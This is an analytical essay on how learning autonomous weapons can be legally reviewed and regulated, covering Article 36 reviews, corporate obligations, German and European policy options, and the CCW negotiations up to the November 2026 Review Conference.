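McKee and Colclough described a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognise them. The army wants to update the software within hours. If the update counts as a substantial modification, the US Army's central review office cannot keep up. If it does not, perhaps nobody will check whether the weapon now mistakes a lorry full of tyres for a tank. McKee and Colclough suggested that legal advisers in the field could conduct preliminary reviews, and that the army should define "substantial modification" more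 strictly.

*Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* (2023) raises a more basic objection to periodic checks. By the time a reviewer examines a newly learned behaviour, the weapon may already have acted on it in combat. Each review would therefore have to cover everything the weapon might plausibly learn before the next one, and designers would have to limit the weapon's learning to what the review covered. This standard is stricter than Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs's proposal and better fits the preventive purpose of Article 36. Their lighter check is enough if engineers retrain the software only between missions and someone examines each new version before deployment.

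Mandatory checks would achieve little for the exported drone. The buyer would have to carry them out, but it did not review the drone even when it was new, and the exporting state normally loses access to the drone after delivery. The exporting state could make later checks a condition of the export licence, though this goes beyond what the article recommends.

### What the reviewer should test

*Taming the Lions* says little about the standard a learning weapon must meet. A traditional review assesses whether a weapon can be used lawfully and leaves distinction, proportionality and precautions to the commander who uses it. That division no longer works when the weapon selects its own targets, because the software then does part of the commander's work.

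Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force proposed an additional "functional review" in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). The reviewer identifies which rules of IHL apply to each targeting function, decides what standard of compliance to require, and obtains data on how the system performs. Testers then try the system in realistic scenarios that vary in terrain, weather and tactical situation, since it may perform a function lawfully in one scenario and unlawfully in another. The reviewer also determines how much human control the weapon needs to be lawful.

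Copeland would also extend reviews across the weapon's life. Lawyers would tell the designers at the outset what the state's obligations are, decide before the weapon is used whether it is lawful, and monitor it in service. This is close to what Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs wanted, but Copeland describes the work in more detail. When Copeland wrote, Australia had added the functional step to its internal guide and planned to try it out over the next one to two years.

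Each state would still choose its own standard. Boulanin and colleagues asked whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5 per cent of the time could pass review, and some of the practitioners they consulted said it depends on the case. A single error rate would not be very informative, because missing a tank is a different failure from attacking a bus. But if governments give a company different answers, it has little to guide its design.

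### Three ways to bind companies

Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs considered three possible outcomes of the Geneva talks. If states agreed only on non-binding standards, these would affect companies mainly through weapons reviews, as design requirements from the governments that buy or license their products. The three problems would matter most under this outcome. Article 36, the campaign group named after the provision, had already objected that national reviews were insufficient without international rules, because states might interpret their duties narrowly and reach inconsistent results.

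A binding treaty would probably require its members to pass laws against developing, acquiring or spreading autonomous weapons that people cannot sufficiently control. Governments could then prosecute companies that broke these laws or make them liable to civil claims. The software firm in the example would have a legal duty of its own for the first time.

Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs conceded that a treaty would have two drawbacks. The major military powers would not join, so a company's obligations would depend on where it was located, which could distort the market. A software firm bound by the treaty might lose orders to a competitor in a country outside it, or move to such a country itself. The treaty would also need precise language, because a court can hardly punish a company for breaking a vague rule, and even states that favour a treaty would struggle to agree on the wording. Hoffberger-Pippan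 and Vohs did not think either drawback was a reason for supporters to give up on a treaty.

If states reached no agreement, companies could regulate themselves. Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs pointed to the expert forum attached to FCAS, the European combat aircraft programme, and to NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI, which include lawfulness, reliability and traceability. They acknowledged that companies would have to adapt the principles, which cover AI in general rather than autonomous weapons specifically. Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs would also add transparency, because companies often keep control of the data behind a system, and a buyer without access to that data may not understand the system.

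Companies can easily withdraw voluntary promises. In its 2021 report, iPRAW wrote that Google had pledged in 2018, after employee protests, not to build AI for weapons, while Microsoft and Amazon appeared more willing to work with the military. Google dropped the pledge in 2025.

In May 2026, Bruun and Goussac, two researchers at SIPRI, wrote on the ICRC's blog that choices about training data and target recognition affect whether an army can use a system lawfully, but warned governments against relying on suppliers to ensure compliance with IHL. They found almost no references to IHL on the websites and recruitment pages of companies such as Anduril, Palantir, Helsing and Lockheed Martin. This is weak evidence, since a company can employ lawyers without advertising it. Their stronger arguments are that compliance also depends on where and how soldiers use a weapon, which no designer controls,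 and that the duty to respect IHL rests primarily with states.

This is a stronger objection to replacing reviews with self-regulation than to the rest of the 2023 article, which called for governments to consult companies but did not propose letting companies judge their own products. But the company that knows an algorithm best also has an interest in selling it. Bruun and Goussac therefore wanted states to be able to verify suppliers' claims, for example through independent tests and contracts that require disclosure. The ICRC likewise holds that a state buying a weapon must conduct its own review and cannot simply adopt the view of the seller or another government.

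Testing is expensive, however, and Boulanin and colleagues noted that the cost may deter states with limited funds. The buyer in the example would then have only the drone maker's assurances, unless the exporting state had examined the drone before licensing the sale.

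## Routes to binding rules, and what Germany and Europe should do

In 2021 Hoffberger-Pippan and her SWP co-authors, including Dahlmann, suggested a very short binding rule on autonomous weapons, a CCW protocol containing only a general duty of human control. Guidance on how much control a weapon needs in a given setting would go into non-binding documents such as collections of best practice. States could then revise the details without reopening the treaty, and a weapon without sufficient human control would still be illegal.

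A short text does not help with states that object to any binding rule. Dahlmann and colleagues expected the United States, some other NATO members, Russia and probably China to refuse one, and saw three options left for Germany. It could promote a treaty outside the CCW without those states, but would then lose the chance to slow the arms race between them even slightly. It could accept the deadlock, which they thought made no sense because the EU and NATO needed a common concept of control anyway. Or it could keep the Geneva talks going with less contentious steps, such as non-binding documents and more detailed versions of the 2019 guiding principles.

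They named no drawback to the last course, which suited Germany's habit of mediating and might win concessions from the United States, Russia and China. An obvious drawback is that a government happy with the status quo can keep discussing non-binding documents for as long as others are willing to take part.

### NATO, the EU and the General Assembly

After Russia invaded Ukraine, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues no longer expected constructive cooperation from Moscow. In July 2022 they advised Germany to prepare for a time after the GGE and compared three other forums.

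Regulating autonomous weapons is outside NATO's remit, but Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues thought the alliance could help its members agree on a position to take elsewhere. NATO's 2021 principles on AI contain very little on how humans and machines should interact. A NATO working party of researchers had been studying that question since 2020, but it used the phrase "meaningful human control", which the United States rejects. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues suggested using the Red Cross's newer wording, "human control and judgement", instead. They also wanted to bring in Austria and Ireland, which are active in Geneva but outside NATO, through the alliance's Partnership for Peace. The drawback was that NATO would be talking only to non-members it had chosen.

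The EU, they argued, could set a standard that others would follow if its members first agreed among themselves. They said this "Brussels effect" had already occurred in cybersecurity. It would probably not work as well for weapons. Foreign companies adopt European rules because they want to sell in Europe, so a European standard might influence American or Israeli arms exporters, but it gives Russia and China no reason to change what they build for their own forces.

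The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, but its resolutions are not binding. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues were less hopeful about the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, because they wrote that it normally adopts resolutions unanimously, so states that disagreed could block a decision. They also feared that China might not vote for a text that Russia opposed, and held that any resolution would need the support of all the major powers for regulation to be credible and lasting. That last condition removes most of the advantage of majority voting, since any major power could prevent such regulation by withholding its support.

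### Going ahead without the major powers

The advice had changed by April 2023, when Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs considered it improbable that all CCW parties would agree on a protocol and far more likely that some states would start an independent process. They wrote that the absence of the major military powers "should certainly not prevent" supporters of a treaty from pursuing it. Even a treaty with limited membership, they argued, could send a strong signal that some states were willing to regulate these weapons further.

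The change is real but smaller than it looks. In all three years Hoffberger-Pippan and her co-authors expected the major powers to stay out of a binding treaty and saw their absence as a drawback. In 2023 Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs still called cooperation with the states that prefer non-binding rules "paramount", and warned treaty supporters to consider what a partial treaty would do to companies. But the outlook for quiet diplomacy had worsened. In 2021 it still had some chance of success and a separate treaty would have competed with it, whereas by 2023 there was much less to lose. The texts also had different readers. The SWP papers advised the German government, which has allies to consider, while the 2023 article partly addressed states that already wanted a treaty. Her co-authors also changed from one text to the next, so the texts don't reliably show how her own opinion changed.

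### The national position they asked for

In 2022 Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues thought Germany could not take an active part in negotiations anywhere until it had decided what it wanted. The coalition that took office in late 2021 had promised to promote the outlawing of lethal autonomous weapons "completely beyond the control of humans". Very few weapons fit that description, if only because somebody has to launch them. Commenting on similar wording in the previous coalition's agreement, Dahlmann and colleagues had pointed out that outlawing (*Ächtung*) need not mean a legally binding ban. According to *New German “Traffic Light Coalition” Ambivalent About Legally Binding Action*, the German section of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was deeply disappointed by this wording, because politicians from two of the governing parties, the Social Democrats and the Greens, had pledged to support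 a binding ban.

Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues wanted the foreign and defence ministries to write a position together. It would call for a ban on fully autonomous systems, in the French-German sense of weapons that can change their own mission, and for limits on partially autonomous ones depending on where an army uses them. In a city, for example, the rules could require a person to watch the weapon and intervene if necessary, while in a purely military setting they could be looser. The position would also cover non-lethal systems, acknowledge the military benefits of autonomy, such as speed, precision and protecting a force's own soldiers, and commit Germany to research.

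Sorting weapons by setting is sensible, but one of their examples shows that the approach needed much more work. They wrote that human intervention would be less relevant for autonomous submarines, which is supported by the fact that few civilians are under water. But radio signals hardly penetrate seawater, so intervention is also much harder there, and a navy would want the exemption whether or not it was justified. iPRAW's model of control, which they recommend in the same paper, requires a person to be able to intervene during the attack. A government would have to decide in its national position whether a submarine that nobody can contact meets that requirement.

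Speed is a harder problem. The 2021 paper cites a working paper by the German army's development office on the dilemma between human control and the possible need to fight at machine speed. Dahlmann and colleagues asked what a duty of human control would mean for Germany's defence if an attacker accepted more automation, and answered only that legal and ethical limits would still apply. The 2022 paper lists speed among the benefits of autonomy and human supervision among the possible requirements, without specifying which should take priority. Speed and supervision are fairly easy to reconcile for a gun that shoots down incoming shells, but not for a drone that has to pick out enemy vehicles on a road with civilian traffic.

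Others in Germany made the same demand. The Metis Institut (2022), at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, warned that without a clear doctrine of human control, Germany risked having trouble operating with its allies and losing influence over regulation. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, published a similar argument, adding that the lack of an official position hindered the testing, certification and purchase of future systems.

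Brink and Stenglin, in *KI im Militär*, reported that the German armed forces had decided to buy loitering munitions although they still had no strategy for AI, and that the defence ministry was promising a concept for the autumn. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it has a target and then dives onto it. Whether it counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether a person or the software picks the target, and a national position should have guided that choice before the purchase. In 2022 Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues had seen the coming rise in defence spending, including a special fund of €100 billion, as the occasion to settle such questions.

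### Weapons that several countries build together

Partners in a joint weapons project have to agree on what the machine will do, whereas a country building alone can leave its policy vague for some time. FCAS, the planned network of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, was the main example in this work. In 2021 Dahlmann and colleagues reported that Germany, France and Spain had not agreed on the limits of its autonomous functions. If the partners settle those limits late, the aircraft may have no suitable link or display through which a person could control it. An independent expert panel was discussing what human control should mean in FCAS. The 2022 paper expressed confidence that the panel would keep the project in line with Germany's promise to outlaw uncontrolled weapons, but the panel could only advise, and the three governments would still have had to agree.

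Rinke (2026) reported in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* that the two countries gave up the fighter at the centre of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in June 2026. The cause was a dispute unrelated to autonomy. According to Tech Times' *Germany Kills €100 Billion FCAS Fighter at ILA Berlin* (2026), the manufacturers Airbus and Dassault had failed for nine years to agree on who should lead, and the project had cost €4 billion without producing a prototype.

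The question of control now applies to whatever follows FCAS. Euronews' *German-led fighter jet consortium launches after FCAS collapse* (2026) describes an Airbus-led group with German backing. Sprenger (2026), in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*, reported that German and Spanish companies wanted public funding to continue because the existing contracts end this year. Aviation Week's *Airbus Wants Decision Soon On Future Fighter Plan* reports that Airbus is still waiting for Berlin and Madrid to choose a path.

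According to Tech Times, Germany's other options include joining the fighter programme of Britain, Italy and Japan or buying more American F-35s. Britain, Japan and the United States signed the 2023 paper that favoured non-binding standards, whereas France and Germany had at least shared a definition and a two-part scheme. If Germany joins an existing programme without its own position on what counts as sufficient control, it will probably end up with its partners' position.

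The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development, does not support lethal autonomous weapons that lack "the possibility for meaningful human control" over selection and engagement decisions in strikes against humans. When the rule was still provisional, Dahlmann and colleagues objected that nobody had said how to test whether a project met this condition, so it was unclear which projects could receive money. The wording is also open to dispute, because a developer might argue that a weapon that targets vehicles does not strike humans, even though there are people inside.

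Most EU states also plan weapons together under Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO). In 2022 Germany and nine other members were developing an uncrewed ground system under Estonian leadership, and Portugal was leading work on an AI-based anti-submarine system. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues could not tell from public data how autonomous these systems would be. They suggested studying such projects and taking the lessons to NATO and the UN. This may be their most practical suggestion for Europe, because ten governments developing the same vehicle can compare actual controls instead of debating what "control" means.

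### The talks after July 2022

The prediction that the GGE would be declared a failure after its July 2022 session was wrong, and Germany had helped to keep the group going. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) records that Germany proposed twenty days of meetings for 2023 and that most states agreed, though Russia and a few others did not. With Norway, the Netherlands and four other states, Germany also circulated a paper that presented the CCW as the only place to discuss the issue. German diplomats were making this argument in the same month that Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues advised Berlin to prepare for what would come after the GGE. Article 36's *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022) criticises the joint effort for taking up half a day and failing to win over the United States.

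According to a speech in the Austrian Parliament, Austria presented a joint statement on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly with the support of 70 states, and the Assembly adopted a resolution on these weapons in 2023. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in the Assembly's First Committee for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists five votes against, from the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, and nine abstentions.

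Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues were therefore wrong that dissenting states could block the First Committee, and China did not join Russia in voting no. But the resolution sent the matter back to the CCW, where Russia and the United States each have a veto. The word "instrument" also helped win votes, because it can mean a treaty or a set of guidelines. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

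The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November for their Review Conference, which sets the GGE's next mandate. In September the GGE had adopted a much weakened report. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had nevertheless proposed fifteen days of negotiations a year for the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries wanted twenty-five days and a draft in 2027.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed during the final night. Løvold favours a treaty, but the account is detailed. Treaty supporters first gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding rules, which states would presume to be a protocol. They then gave up that presumption. At about two in the morning, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions.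 By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The mixture of binding and non-binding provisions resembled what Dahlmann and colleagues had proposed in 2021, and it met the opposition they had expected. The night's negotiations also offer little support for their softer approach, because the majority made repeated concessions and got very little in return.

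The GGE now has until the end of 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and states will decide only then whether it should be binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, attributed the outcome to Russia, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blamed the United States. Both accounts are fair, because Russia refused the word "negotiate" and the United States pressed for voluntary norms. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted it. The 2021 Review Conference had already told the GGE to elaborate "possible measures", so the outcome adds only the word "instrument" and a two-year timetable.

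Hoffberger-Pippan and her co-authors misjudged how long the GGE would last, but they were right that it could not produce a binding rule against Russia's will. The 2023 forecast has not yet been proved right or wrong. There is no protocol, and in November 2026 the leading treaty supporters, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked the CCW for one instead of starting a process elsewhere. Germany was not among the seven states that JURIST names as leading that effort.

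### Leaving the CCW

Human Rights Watch had already concluded in 2022 that treaty supporters should leave the CCW. It argued that the members had no common purpose, that the consensus rule let a few of them block the rest, and that nothing forced them to finish. Russia and India had also tried to stop campaign groups from speaking. States had escaped similar deadlocks before by negotiating the bans on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) in independent conferences, and the nuclear weapons ban (2017) in a process that the General Assembly began. Each took seven to fifteen months from launch to agreed text. The campaign group Article 36 added that states were already converging on what human control requires, including limits on where and for how long a weapon operates, so supporters could expect a well-drafted treaty to gain broad support.

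Human Rights Watch answered the objection about missing military powers by saying that anyone could join an independent process, and that more than half of the states with stockpiles of cluster munitions had taken part in negotiating the ban on those weapons. It also expected a strong treaty to stigmatise the worst autonomous weapons, so that even states outside it would hesitate to use them. Work in the CCW could continue at the same time.

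The precedents are less encouraging than this suggests. No nuclear-armed state took part in negotiating the nuclear ban. Human Rights Watch counts that as an advantage, because those states weren't there to oppose ambitious provisions, but a treaty on autonomous weapons is supposed to change what armies do. The mine ban did change what many armies did, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave it because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined. European governments would face the same pressure to leave a treaty on autonomous weapons, and more if fighting at machine speed proves to be an advantage.

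Stigma may also be weaker for autonomous weapons. A doctor can recognise a mine injury, and an unexploded bomblet shows what kind of weapon was used. But a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person or a program chose its target, so a state outside the treaty could deny doing anything wrong.

A treaty among willing states would therefore do little to restrain Russia or the United States, and the 2021 worry that it would not slow the arms race was justified. It would most reliably affect its own members. If enough European states joined, they would have an agreed standard of human control for the Defence Fund, PESCO projects and the next fighter, which the 2021 paper said Europe needed whatever happened in Geneva. Germany would have to weigh this against the difficulty of fighting beside allies who had not accepted the same limits. It could keep its seat in the GGE, so it could still follow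 the 2023 advice to pursue a treaty and keep talking to the states that reject one.
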